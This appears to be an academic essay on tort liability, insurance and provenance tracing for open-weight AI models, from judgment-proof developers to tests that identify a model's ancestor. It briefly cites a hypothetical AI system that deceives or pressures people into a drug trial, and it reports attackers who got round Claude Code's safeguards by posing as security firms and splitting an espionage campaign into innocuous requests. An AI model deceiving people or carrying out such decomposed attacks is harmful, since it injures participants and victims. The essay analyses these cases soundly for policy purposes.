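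*Open Source AI, Open Liability AI* (Choi, 2026) argues that a public benefit does not excuse carelessness. Some people argue that free model weights deserve special protection because they are a gift to the public, and Choi compares this with charitable immunity, the discredited doctrine that protected charities from being sued. Choi's argument is a good reason to apply negligence law to open-weight releases, but it does not show that a careful publisher should be liable too.

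### When the releaser cannot pay

If the firm has only 3,000 in assets, it cannot lose more than that, so its expected payments under strict liability are only 6 without care and 3 with it. Care would cost 10 and save 3, so the firm skips it, releases the model and expects to make 19. If the disaster happens, the victims recover a tenth of their losses.

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of an electric utility with $100 million in assets considering a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses. The utility may build the plant when it shouldn't, and then spend too little on safety. Shavell finds that limited assets weaken the incentive to take care, but less so under negligence than under strict liability. Under negligence, a party that takes due care avoids liability altogether, while under strict liability taking care only makes it less likely that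 the party will have to pay.

In the example, a firm with assets $A$ saves $0.002A$ by taking care under negligence and $0.001A$ under strict liability. It will spend 10 on care only if the saving is more than 10.

| Firm's assets | Under negligence | Under strict liability |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5,000 | Releases without care | Releases without care |
| 5,000 to 10,000 | Releases with care | Releases without care |
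| 10,000 to 15,000 | Releases with care | Releases with care |
| Above 15,000 | Releases with care | Does not release |

Strict liability is better only if the firm could pay at least half of the loss. It is worse than negligence for a firm with assets between 5,000 and 10,000. Shavell's model treats care as effort, but *On the Judgment Proof Problem* reaches the opposite ranking when care costs money. This distinction hardly matters in the example, because spending 10 makes little difference to a firm with assets in the thousands.

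*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) finds little evidence that the major AI developers are judgment-proof in the traditional sense. Cristian Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which did not fund the research. This is reassuring for moderate disasters, but no company could pay for a loss of trillions of dollars. The finding also does not apply to a student or small laboratory that publishes a modified model, who would be in the top row of the table.

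Shavell considers several remedies. A minimum asset requirement keeps poor firms out, but it also excludes firms that could easily pay for the expected harm, such as a chemical plant with expected losses of 100,000 dollars and a worst case of several million. Lawmakers can also make a parent company liable, regulate safety directly or use criminal penalties.

Compulsory insurance is more precise if the insurer can see how careful the firm is. In the example, a fair premium for full cover would be 30 with care and 60 without it, so the firm would not release the model, however small its assets. But if the insurer cannot see how careful the firm is, it must charge the same premium either way, and the firm has no financial reason to take care. An AI insurer could check fairly easily that a hosted service has a misuse filter, but it would find it much harder to tell whether training had removed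 a model's dangerous tendencies.

### Charging for near misses

Some disasters would be too large for any insurer, and an extreme one might leave no working courts. Weil therefore proposes that when a smaller accident reveals a risk of catastrophe, courts charge the developer for that risk by adding punitive damages to the victims' compensation.

Weil imagines an AI system that runs a drug trial and deceives or pressures people into taking part. A hundred participants each suffer 100,000 dollars in harm, or 10 million in total. A court finds that deploying the system created a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing 1 trillion dollars, which is an expected harm of 2 billion. It divides that amount among the participants, awarding each another 20 million in punitive damages.

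This works only if near misses are common enough. Suppose the firm has assets of 3,000 and near misses are ten times as likely as disasters, with a probability of 2% without care and 1% with it. If the firm were charged 3,000 for each near miss, its expected payments would be 60 without care and 30 with it, the same as under full strict liability for the disaster, so it would not release the model. If near misses were only twice as likely as disasters, the charge would have to be 15,000, which the firm could not pay.

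Weil's magazine essay makes the same point on a larger scale. If there were 1,000 warning incidents for every catastrophe, punitive damages could cover harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss. If there were only ten, punitive damages probably would not deter the most extreme risks. Weil also recognises that developers might find cheap ways to prevent the warning incidents without making a catastrophe much less likely.

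American courts normally require malice or recklessness for punitive damages and have no precedent for basing them on harm that did not happen, so Weil thinks legislation is the more likely route. The Liability Convention has nothing similar. Near-miss damages would not compensate the victims of an actual catastrophe, because the money goes to the people hurt in the smaller accident.

Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance that increases with the dangerous capabilities of their models. A developer could deploy a model only if an insurer agreed to cover it or the developer raised enough capital to insure itself. Weil and Arnold (2025) argue in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, their comments on a California report, that insurance alone will not make companies bear the costs they create. If a developer owes its victims nothing, its liability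 insurer has nothing to pay and no reason to demand more safety.

### The nuclear model

Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes a liability rule based on the one for nuclear power. Frontier developers would be strictly liable for events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Only they would be liable, their liability would be capped, and they would have to carry insurance. They would still have some defences, for example that a victim wrongfully caused the damage or failed to limit it.

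The cap helps insurers because they have to hold enough capital for the worst case. If the possible payout has no limit, an insurer will either refuse the business or charge a very high premium. Channelling stops one accident from triggering several policies. Suppose insurers can commit 10,000 in total to one possible accident. If the developer, the hosting site, the cloud provider and the company running the agent could all be liable, the insurers might have to split that capacity into four policies of 2,500. With channelling, they can give the developer the whole 10,000. Channelling also reduces legal argument by leaving fewer defendants.

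Victims bear the cost of both restrictions. Under a cap of 12,000, they would recover 40% of a 30,000 loss, and someone else would have to pay the rest. Channelling would stop them from suing a wealthy company that had carelessly given an agent access to its payment system, so such companies would have less reason to be careful.

The cap's effect on safety depends on how much the developer could have paid without it. If the law requires insurance up to the cap of 12,000 and insurers can observe care, a fair premium is 12 with care and 24 without. The firm therefore takes care and releases the model, with an expected profit of 3. This arrangement improves the outcome for the firm with assets of 3,000, which would otherwise have skipped care and left its victims to recover much less. It worsens the outcome for a firm with assets of 40,000, because full liability would have prevented a release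 that costs society 15.

The example also helps explain why Weil and Trout disagree about caps. Trout argues that raising the cap far above about $200 billion would mostly reduce AI activity without making developers more careful, and that AI's benefits to outsiders justify keeping premiums affordable. Weil rejects the cap in America's Price-Anderson Act as a model for AI because he wants developers to bear the risk of the worst outcomes. If the most dangerous releases do more harm than good, the rule is meant to reduce activity. Trout answers the usual objection to caps by arguing that a company's assets already limit what it can pay, so a cap set well above those assets, together with compulsory insurance, increases what victims receive.

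The Liability Convention has no channelling and no cap, although its drafters argued over a cap in the 1960s. States can accept this because they can pay out of taxes, whereas companies usually need an insurer. A rule that makes AI companies pay would therefore probably need a cap or, as with American launches, public money above the insured amount. Neither would be needed if the rule made states pay.

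Trout also expects insurers to make developers safer, as they have in the nuclear industry. Because American nuclear insurers pool their capacity, they do not compete for customers by relaxing their standards. They employ specialist engineers, inspect plants and share their recommendations. A mutual insurer owned by the utilities requires its members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which also carries out inspections. The Institute once showed a utility's board the warnings that its managers had ignored, and two top executives lost their jobs. Similar oversight could work for the few companies that train frontier models, but it would be hard to repeat with thousands of people who publish modified versions.

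### What insurers cover today

Trout wrote in late 2025 that most existing insurance policies do not mention AI. Brokers generally expect ordinary business policies to cover most of the small losses seen so far, such as those from false information or copyright violations. That could change quickly, because insurers are adding more AI exclusions. Verisk, which supplies standard policy wording to American insurers, had prepared new exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies.

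Catastrophes are mostly uninsured already. Existing policies almost certainly exclude losses from war-like acts, nuclear or radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, and they limit the payment for any single claim. An AI-assisted attack on a power grid could fall under both the war and infrastructure exclusions.

Trout does not expect the market to fill this gap on its own. He recommends requiring the major developers to carry insurance that covers only catastrophes, preferably from a single specialised insurer that they own jointly. The requirement would bar pure captives, insurance subsidiaries that cover only their parent company, because they would keep the risk inside the same business.

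*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes a similar industry mutual and two ways to increase the money available. The mutual could sell catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose some or all of their money if a specified disaster occurs, but these are hard to sell at present because developers know far more about the risks than investors do. The law could also make the rest of the industry pay what a bankrupt developer still owes. This would give developers a reason to watch one another, although they might use the rule to keep out newcomers, including publishers of open weights. The paper favours strict liability for some catastrophic harms because insurers could then concentrate on the technical risk instead of predicting who would win a negligence case.

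There is also an insurance argument against strict liability. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, argues that strict liability would greatly increase duplicate cover, because companies would have to insure against many injuries that people's own policies already cover. If the extra cost exceeds the safety benefit, the rule hurts the people it should protect. The argument is strongest for a company's customers, who would pay the extra cost through higher prices. It is weaker for a foreign bystander who buys nothing from the company, and for catastrophes, which existing policies mostly exclude.

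### Several injurers and a victim who could have helped

So far the example has had one injurer and a helpless victim. Now suppose a developer and a company that runs an agent on its model share an expected loss of 30 equally. The company could spend 6 on closer supervision and reduce the expected loss to 20. This would reduce the total loss by 10 but the company's share by only 5, so the company does not pay for the supervision. If the company is judgment-proof, joint and several liability leaves the developer with the whole loss, and the company saves nothing by being careful.

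One solution is for the developer of a hosted model to require supervision in its contract and close the accounts of customers who do not comply. Someone who publishes free weights can write the same condition into a licence, but has little power to enforce it. The other solution is for the law to divide the loss according to fault, as the Convention does among launching states when their shares of fault can be established. That gives the company a reason to supervise the agent, provided the company can pay its share. Victims still do not have to prove fault, but the liable parties have to argue about it among themselves.

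Joint liability also does little to help cover the very largest losses. In a discussion under *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil estimates that it would increase the largest payable loss by less than a factor of ten.

Victims can take precautions too. Suppose a bank can reduce its expected loss from 10 to 5 by spending 2 on fixing its software. If it will receive full compensation anyway, it has no financial reason to do so. Shavell therefore combines strict liability with a defence of contributory negligence, which denies compensation to victims who did not take reasonable care. The Convention's defence, which covers only gross negligence or intent, could increase losses if it made banks and hospitals slower to fix known security flaws. Delays, legal costs and lost customers would still give them some reason to act.

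With the defence, the bank would fix its software but might still put too many of its systems online, because it would not bear the remaining risk. Shavell proves that no liability rule can lead both the injurer and the victim to choose the right level of activity. Each would have to bear the whole loss, and a rule that only moves money between them cannot make both do so. *Sharing Residual Liability* considers dividing the loss that remains after both have taken care, which would give each part of the right incentive.

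Shavell's analysis favours strict liability where the injurer's activity is unusual and risky and the victims are living normal lives. Individual bystanders to a model release fit that description well. Large organisations that run their own computer systems fit it less well, so the proposed rule should reduce their compensation when they have shown ordinary carelessness.

### The estimates that theory needs

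Economic theory cannot say which rule is better for a particular release without an estimate of the risk. In the example with outside benefits of 50, the better rule depends on the chance that a careful release causes a disaster:

| Chance of disaster with care | Is a careful release worth it to society? | Strict liability | Negligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.05% | Yes | Allows it | Allows it |
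| 0.05% to about 0.22% | Yes | Prevents it | Allows it |
| Above about 0.22% | No | Prevents it | Allows it |

These figures assume that the firm can pay in full and that care is still worth its cost. A probability of 0.05% means one disaster in 2,000 releases, and 0.22% means one in about 450. There will be too few frontier releases to learn from experience which rate applies, and each new model differs from the last. Trout accepts that insurers will have too few accident records and will need to model how disasters could happen.

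Under strict liability, a court does not have to estimate the risk to decide who pays, because the developer makes its own estimate before the release. Weil considers this an advantage because developers understand their models better than regulators do. But an optimistic developer can still underestimate the risk. If the true chance is 0.1% and the firm believes it is 0.02%, the firm expects to pay 6 instead of 30 and releases the model. Trout worries that the most successful developers will often be those that underestimate the risk most. This is one reason to require insurance, since the premium reflects the insurer's estimate instead of the developer's.

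Ramakrishnan warns that the threat of liability can also discourage developers from investigating and disclosing risks. Strict liability should reduce this problem for ordinary compensation, because the developer owes the same amount whatever it knew. Weil's near-miss damages could bring the problem back, since an internal test showing a high risk of catastrophe would support a larger award.

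## Tracing a fine-tuned or redistributed model to its releaser

Liability can deter releasers only if victims can find them. Canada could easily show that Cosmos 954 was Soviet, but someone harmed by a modified open-weight model has to work out which earlier models the file came from, and then who published each version. Hosting sites keep records of both, but many are incomplete. Statistical tests can often identify a model's ancestor anyway, but they don't reveal who uploaded the file, and researchers have tried them mostly on fairly small models.

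### How far open-weight models spread

Hugging Face, an American company, runs the main website for publishing weights. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) reports that the site had over 300,000 model repositories in August 2023. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, counted 1,922,385 models on 8 August 2025. The site therefore gained roughly 2,200 models a day over those two years, whereas the world launched fewer than 300 rockets in all of 2024. The models also end up in other people's software. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (2025) found 136,375 entries on GitHub, a code-sharing site, that used 6,999 of the models.

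Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, mapped the family trees of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. A tree starts with a base model and links each derived model to its parent. The tree for IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, had 147 members in five generations. IBM's model had 18 direct children, but only two of them had descendants. Many other trees are also wide and shallow, though some lines of descent run to nearly 40 generations. The actual lineages are more complex than these trees show, because the researchers could count only the links that uploaders had recorded, and they measured depth by following one parent of each merged model.

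*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 leading open language models. By March 2026 they had been downloaded 2.04 billion times, six times the figure a year earlier. Downloads are only a rough guide to use, because automated systems fetch the same model repeatedly, while a company can download a model once and serve millions of people with it. By February 2026, 69% of the new derived models the report tracked came from Alibaba's Qwen family. A rule that always made the first releaser pay would send a large share of claims to this one Chinese company.

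Some fine-tuned models are easy to trace. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists several levels of access between a fully closed model and a fully open one. At one of these levels, customers fine-tune a model through the developer's own service, so the developer knows which customer ordered which version. Nobody has that record for models fine-tuned from downloaded weights. Further training of those weights can also remove a model's safeguards, so a derived model may be more dangerous than the one its first releaser tested.

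### What the records leave out

People who upload a model to Hugging Face can record its base model, its licence and how they modified it. They can also describe the model on a page called a model card. Laufer and colleagues found no card for about a third of all models. Models with a recorded base model or derived model nearly always had one, but a derived model's card was on average about half as long as its base model's. About 30% of derived models had cards with wording that marked the text as automatically generated.

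Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting*, examined 317,133 language models and found that more than half of the entries for licence and method of change were empty. They trained classifiers to fill the gaps from each model's configuration file, which lists the settings that software needs to load it. They could then follow how each model was made from its parent in 131,788 chains, up from 31,795. Reuse is thus probably several times more common than the records show. But most of the added chains rest on predictions, which would be weak evidence against a particular company.

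The record of the base model may also be missing. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) describes a test in which software must name the base model of each of 2,055 derived models. When the software could use only the network of links between models and other items on the site, it ranked the right base first about 44% of the time. Moving any base model named in the text of the model card to the top of the list raised the average score from 0.55 to 0.83, where the right answer earns 1 in first place, 1/2 in second and 1/3 in third. This improvement depended on uploaders having named the base model truthfully, so the method would not help with an uploader who wanted to hide it.

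Licences also change between a model and its derivatives. Among 320,065 parent-child pairs, Laufer and colleagues found that the child had a different licence in 14.98%. The change was usually from a restrictive licence to a looser one. Google's Gemma licence requires anyone who passes on a derived model to include a copy of the agreement, but when a child of a Gemma model had a different licence, the new licence most often had no such requirement.

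Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust the Label*, followed 232,270 chains from a dataset to a model to an application. In 62.3% of them, at least one link declared no recognisable licence. Licences written for AI models, which may forbid uses such as surveillance, carried over in only 4.2% of the steps from model to application. StarCoder, a code-writing model, has such a licence, but 314 of the 321 applications that used it and declared a licence did not list that licence. The sample covers popular models that declare their training data, which only about 7% of models on Hugging Face do, so licences may be carried over more or less often elsewhere on the site.

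The *Permissive-Washing* audit examined the simplest licences, which mainly require users to keep a short notice. It found that 95.8% of the models labelled with such a licence lacked the licence text. Even when models came with both the text and a copyright notice, only 5.75% of the applications built on them kept the notice.

These findings add to the doubts about putting liability waivers in licences, because the company that eventually runs the model may never have seen the terms.

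### Comparing weights

When records don't show which model a copy came from, an expert who has both files can compare the weights. Each layer of a neural network contains many small calculating elements, called hidden units, whose order is arbitrary. Training starts from random numbers, so there is no reason to expect the seventeenth unit in one model to resemble the seventeenth unit in a model trained separately. Fine-tuning keeps the original order, so each unit in a fine-tuned copy should still resemble the unit in the same position in the original.

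*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes a test for whether two models are related. The test takes the same layer from both models, pairs the units that are most alike, and checks whether the pairing follows the original order, with unit 1 matched to unit 1, unit 2 to unit 2, and so on. If the models are unrelated, every order is equally likely. With only ten units, a perfect match would happen by chance once in $10!$, or 3,628,800, tries, and real layers have thousands of units. The test then combines the results from all the layers into one probability.

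The researchers tried the test on 21 models with the same 7-billion-parameter design. It identified all 69 related pairs among the 210 possible pairs, with a very small probability that the matches were due to chance. It still recognised Llemma as a relative of Llama 2, even though Llemma had been trained on another 750 billion tokens (short pieces of text), more than a third of the amount used to train Llama 2. The researchers also trained two models on the same data from different random starting points, and the test did not mistake them for relatives.

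Someone can hide a model's origin from the simple test by shuffling the model's units, which doesn't change what the model does. The researchers built a second version that compares two sets of internal values, which should still correspond to each other after any shuffle. It lacks the first test's mathematical guarantee, but it separated the 69 related pairs from the 141 unrelated ones. It also worked after the researchers replaced single layers and retrained them from scratch. It can also show when only some of a model's layers came from another model, which would help if someone had spliced models together.

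An expert needs the suspect model's weights for this. They are easy to get if they are on a public website, but a company that runs a private copy would have to hand it over, perhaps under a court order.

### Comparing outputs

If the weights are out of reach, an expert can still send both models the same questions. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, give each model a set of short random prompts and record the next token it produces. For $T$ prompts, the similarity between a candidate parent $f$ and a suspect model $g$ is

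$$\mu = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T} \mathbf{1}\left(f(x_j) = g(x_j)\right),$$

the share of prompts on which they agree. Unrelated models agree sometimes as well, so the researchers also measure the suspect's similarity to a set of control models. They name $f$ as the parent only if it agrees with the suspect significantly more often than every control does.

Suppose a suspect model agrees with a candidate parent on 40% of 3,000 prompts and with the closest control on 30%. The gap is about eight times the typical random variation, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. If the figures were 31% and 30%, the gap would be smaller than that variation and the test would be inconclusive.

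The researchers applied the method to more than 600 models with up to 4 billion parameters. With 3,000 prompts, 90–95% of the parents it named were correct, and it found 80–90% of the true parent-child pairs. Using more prompts found more true pairs but also more false ones, because the test also detected similarities with other causes, such as similar training data. The results depended heavily on the choice of controls. With only four controls picked at random, the share of correct answers fell to 55% for a group of general-purpose models and below 10% for a more varied group.

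A court would usually start with a particular suspected parent. That is an easier problem, and the researchers report almost no false matches for it. The output test seems good enough to support a civil claim, especially alongside other evidence. The bigger risk is that it misses a real parent. Heavy further training can hide the resemblance, and the researchers did not test it against people trying to hide a model's origin.

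Tracing becomes harder as the chain of models gets longer. If an expert had an independent 85% chance of detecting each link, they would establish all five links in a five-link chain only about 44% of the time. Comparing the last model directly with the first avoids compounding the chance of a miss, but the resemblance may be faint by then, and the comparison doesn't identify who made the versions in between.

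Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models*, look for more than one ancestor. They rank the candidates by how closely their outputs match the suspect model's and check whether the closest one stands out from the rest by more than chance would explain. If it does, they add it to the set of likely ancestors, remove it from the candidates and repeat until no candidate stands out. In tests with two true ancestors among 50 candidates, the final set contained both ancestors 96% of the time and averaged 2.1 members. The two ancestors were successive generations of a family, and no model had more than 3 billion parameters. The researchers found only 13 models with three known ancestors, too few for a proper test, whereas the deepest trees on Hugging Face have 40 generations.

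### Marks planted by the developer

A developer can make tracing easier by planting a fingerprint before release, training the model to give an odd, fixed answer to a few secret prompts. If a suspect model gives the same answers, it almost certainly descends from the marked one. Researchers measure how well a fingerprint survives changes to the model by the share of secret prompts that still work.

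Test results vary widely once a marked model has been changed. In *KinGuard* (2026), researchers fine-tuned marked models on datasets of 6,000 to 52,000 examples, and one older scheme, Chain&Hash, disappeared completely. The paper's own scheme held up better, and it stayed near 100% when the marked model was merged with a mathematics model in several ways and proportions. In *DNF* (2026), what appears to be the same older scheme also fell to 0% after fine-tuning, but an instruction-based scheme stayed at 100% and survived merging fairly well. *KinGuard* found what seems to be that same instruction-based scheme unreliable after fine-tuning and quick to vanish in a merge. Since each paper promotes its own scheme, a court would want independent tests before relying on any of them.

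Merging a marked model with an unmarked one weakens the mark. *FPEdit* (2025) reports a scheme whose mark survived compression almost intact but weakened as the unmarked model's share of the merge grew. Fine-tuning can also be designed to erase planted marks while keeping the model useful, as *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025) mentions.

Most of this research aims to protect intellectual property, so it assumes that a developer wants to prove a model is its own. Under the proposed rule, that proof could cost the developer billions of dollars. A developer that expected claims would rather leave its models unmarked, so the law would have to require marks and have someone outside the company keep the secret prompts.

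### Models trained on another model's outputs

Comparing weights does not reveal that one model was distilled from another. The student model starts from its own random weights or from a different base model, so Zhu and colleagues count it as independent of its teacher. Any evidence of the link has to come from the text the student generates.

Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, look for a student model's teacher by comparing the student with an earlier version of itself. For each possible teacher, they measure the average loss of both versions on the teacher's text. A lower loss means the model predicts the text better. The teacher's score is $\ell_R - \ell_S$, where $\ell_R$ is the earlier version's loss and $\ell_S$ is the student's, and the highest score identifies the likely teacher.

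Suppose the student's loss on one teacher's text falls from 1.8 before the suspected distillation to 1.2 after, while its loss on a second teacher's text falls from 0.9 to 0.8. The score is the drop in loss, which is 0.6 for the first teacher and 0.1 for the second. The method therefore picks the first teacher, whose style the student has moved towards, even though the loss is still lower on the second teacher's text, which was easier to predict from the start.

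The researchers made 24 student models, one for each combination of four base models, three teachers and two sets of prompts, and kept the 19 that had improved. The method picked the right teacher from four candidates for all 19. A test that didn't use the earlier version, and relied only on the probability the student assigned to each teacher's text, was right in 29% of cases for one teacher and never for the other two. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

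These are very good results for a narrow problem, in which each student had one teacher and distillation was its last stage of training. Real developers may use several teachers at different stages. Rawat and colleagues say that the families of modern models are already so entangled that even finding clean examples to test was hard. A suspect may also refuse to supply an earlier version of its model. *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (2025) offers a method that needs the student's weights but not the teacher's, which would suit cases where the teacher was a company's closed model.

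A developer can also put a hidden statistical pattern, a watermark, into everything its model writes, and look for traces of it in suspected students. *Watermark Basins* (2026) reports experiments with students of 24 designs, from 135 million to 8.2 billion parameters. Across four teachers, the method caught 96–100% of the distilled models at a threshold meant to flag one unrelated model in 20. That threshold is fine for checking one suspect, but anyone screening 1,000 unrelated models should expect about 50 false alarms. The method also works only if the teacher's developer added the watermark before the student's makers collected the teacher's text.

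Even a perfect test would not settle whether the developer of a teacher model is liable for the student. The developer may have forbidden distillation and tried to block it, and holding it liable for a model it never released would stretch the idea of a launch very far.

### A coding model with an undisclosed base

In March 2026 Cursor, an American company that makes AI coding software, released a model called Composer 2 without disclosing that it was built on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026), this came out after Kimi employees examined Composer 2. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) credits users who noticed references to Kimi and pressed Cursor for an explanation. Cursor confirmed that it had used Kimi and said it held the commercial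 licence through Fireworks, a company that hosts models for others.

Nobody alleged that Composer 2 had harmed anyone, but the case shows how tracing works under good conditions. The base model left visible traces, its makers wanted credit, and there was a known company to ask. Moonshot would have had less reason to look so closely if proving the connection had made it liable for Cursor's product.

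It is also unclear who should count as the releaser. According to VentureBeat, Cursor said that about a quarter of the computing power used for Composer 2 went into the Kimi base and the rest into Cursor's own training. But computing power is a poor measure of responsibility, since a small amount of fine-tuning can add a dangerous skill, while a large amount may add only fluency in a programming language.

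### Five parties and one harmful file

A hypothetical case combines these difficulties. A lab in state 1 releases a model's weights. A firm in state 2 fine-tunes the model and publishes its version. An anonymous user merges that version with another model and uploads the result to a platform in state 3. A company in state 4 downloads the file and runs it as an agent, which wrecks the computer systems of a hospital in a neighbouring state. The hospital can prove that the model caused the damage.

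The table applies each part of the Liability Convention's definition of a launching state, treating a company's release as its home state's act.

| Party | Launches | Procures a launch | Provides territory or a facility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab, state 1 | Yes, the original model | No | Yes, for the original model |
| Firm, state 2 | Yes, the fine-tuned version | Unlikely | Yes, for the fine-tuned version |
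| Anonymous user, state unknown | Yes, the merged file | No | Unknown |
| Platform, state 3 | Probably not | No | Yes, for the merged file |
| Company, state 4 | Only if running a model is a launch | Unlikely | Only if running a model is a launch |

The liability of states 1 and 2 depends on whether the merged file is a new object. If it is, neither state launched it. If their weights count as component parts, both remain liable, much as a state is for a fragment of its satellite. The releaser of the other model in the merge would be in the same position, which adds a sixth party.

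The word "procures" adds little, because the firm and the company resemble someone who buys a satellite already in orbit. The firm benefited from the lab's release and the company from the user's upload, but neither had asked or paid for that release or upload.

State 4 is the hardest to classify. The company chose the agent's task and gave it access to the outside world, so it had more control over the events than anyone else. But the Convention has no separate category for an operator, so State 4 is liable only if a tribunal decides that starting an agent counts as a launch.

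That leaves state 3 as the clearest match, since its platform provided the facility for the file that did the damage. The lab and the firm may well have used the same platform. No American government is likely to accept this reading of the definition. Hugging Face is based in the United States, so the United States could become a launching state for most of the world's open-weight models, including Chinese ones and the versions that strangers make from them.

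Unlike the owner of a launch pad, the platform cannot inspect everything that passes through it. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* calls Hugging Face a potential "chokepoint" for AI policy, which is true in that it could check accounts, keep records and remove files. Those powers are a good reason to require records and prompt removal, but a much weaker reason to make the platform guarantee the safety of everything it stores.

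### Who pays under three rules

The choice of rule matters more than the definition. Suppose the hospital loses $300 million. The lab has assets of $5 billion, the firm $40 million, the platform $100 million and the company $30 million. Nobody can find the anonymous user. Suppose also that a tribunal would put 10% of the fault on the lab, 20% on the firm, 50% on the user, 5% on the platform and 15% on the company. The table shows what each would finally pay, in millions of dollars.

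| | Share by fault | First releaser pays | All pay jointly and severally | Last substantial modifier pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab | 30 | 300 | 215 | 0 |
| Firm | 60 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| Anonymous user | 150 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Platform | 15 | 0 | 15 | 0 |
| Company | 45 | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| Hospital recovers | | 300 | 300 | 0 |

If the first releaser pays, the hospital recovers everything, but $270 million of the lab's payment is for other people's choices. The firm, the user and the company pay nothing, so they have no reason to be more careful. The lab can respond only before release, by testing its models more or by not publishing the weights. The merged file also has at least two original releasers, and the rule provides no way to divide the loss among them.

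Under joint and several liability, the hospital can collect its entire loss from the lab. The lab then recovers $40 million from the firm, which is all the firm has, $15 million from the platform and $30 million from the company. The lab bears the user's entire share and the amounts the firm and the company cannot pay. This rule gives each party with money some reason to take care. But if nobody could establish the shares of fault, the Convention would divide the loss equally among the five parties, and the platform would owe $60 million instead of $15 million. Tribunals would probably often divide losses equally, because it is so hard to establish who changed what.

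A rule that makes the last substantial modifier pay puts the cost on someone close to the dangerous change. It would work well for a product like Composer 2, whose maker is a known company. In the example it fails completely, because the last modifier is the anonymous user. If a tribunal decided the merge was not substantial, the firm would be liable instead, and the hospital would recover $40 million at most. The lab would pay nothing either way, even if it had released the weights knowing the model was unusually dangerous. A company could also exploit the rule by passing its own risky model through an anonymous account.

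The rules also require different evidence. Under the first-releaser rule, the hospital has to trace the file back to the original model, which could be many generations away. Under the last-modifier rule, it only has to identify whoever made the most recent change, but tests of weights and outputs can't establish that. Under joint and several liability, it only has to prove a connection to one solvent party. This makes joint and several liability the most practical of the three rules for victims, although its fairness to the lab depends on how often the other parties can pay.

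The law could reduce the unfairness by making the last identifiable modifier pay first and earlier releasers pay only what the victim cannot collect, much as France proposed for states that lent their launch sites. In the example, if the company and the platform were outside the rule, the firm would pay its $40 million and the lab the remaining $260 million. The lab would pay only slightly less than under the first-releaser rule, because there is so little money further down the chain. It would save much more if the firm were large or insured.

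### Would a compulsory register solve the problem?

Supporters of the proposed rule could reply that governments should require everyone to register models and name the models each was derived from. The idea has some political support. In a joint report on Chinese AI models, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) finds that these models are already widely used across the American economy and that much of this use is "hard to track". One group of its recommendations is headed "Know What Is Running".

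A register would work best for original frontier releases, whose developers governments can easily identify. It would also fix many gaps left in records by accident. Ajibode and colleagues suggest that a website could fill in missing records automatically when someone uploads a model. This would support an "AI bill of materials", a verifiable list of what went into the model.

The platform could check the parents an uploader names. Suppose it compares a new upload's weights with those of 1,000 registered base models of the same design. If it accepted any match with a 1-in-20 probability of arising by chance, an unrelated upload would match about 50 of them. Lowering that threshold to one in a billion would reduce the probability of even one false match to about one in a million. The related models that Zhu and colleagues tested with their main methods would still pass, because their results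 were far less likely than that to arise by chance. Such automatic checks look practical for models that nobody has disguised.

They would not stop someone who wants to avoid the register. In the example, the anonymous user could shuffle the units, upload the file to a site in a country without a register, or send it to the company directly. Lambert and Brand note that people already distribute models through other channels, such as the ModelScope platform. Copies downloaded before the register began would remain in circulation. Someone could also register a student model trained on another model's outputs as an original work, and a comparison of weights would appear to confirm the false claim. The UN's register of space objects has gaps too.

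The platform could require uploaders to prove their identity, which would deal with many casual offenders but burden students and hobbyists who publish thousands of harmless models. A determined criminal could still use a stolen identity. Even if the hospital knew the user's name, it would not recover much money, since most individuals could pay only a tiny part of $300 million.

Putting the duty on organisations that run models would probably be more effective. The company in state 4 has an address, customers and assets. The law could require the company to record exactly which file it runs and where the file came from, and treat the company as the releaser if it cannot name a registered source. Companies would then have a reason to avoid anonymous files, and uploaders who wanted commercial users would have a reason to register. The hospital would still recover only $30 million from this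 company unless the law also required the company to carry insurance.

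## Proving what caused the harm when users or agents act

Even under absolute liability, a victim who has traced a model to its releaser must prove that the model caused the damage. A person or an AI agent usually acts between the release and the harm. For example, a criminal picks a target, an employee gives an agent a password, or the agent does something nobody asked for. In the best-documented incidents of 2025 and 2026, the victim seldom had all the records needed to prove what happened.

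### Spying through a hosted agent

In mid-September 2025 the American AI company Anthropic found that customers were using its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into other organisations' computers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. The operators pretended to work for security firms and split the job into small requests that looked legitimate on their own.

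Anthropic established the model's role from its own records. At peak times the requests came several per second, far too fast for people to type. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80–90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. Over ten days the company mapped the operation, banned accounts as it identified them, and notified victims and the authorities. Its report gives no figure for the losses and mentions no payment or lawsuit.

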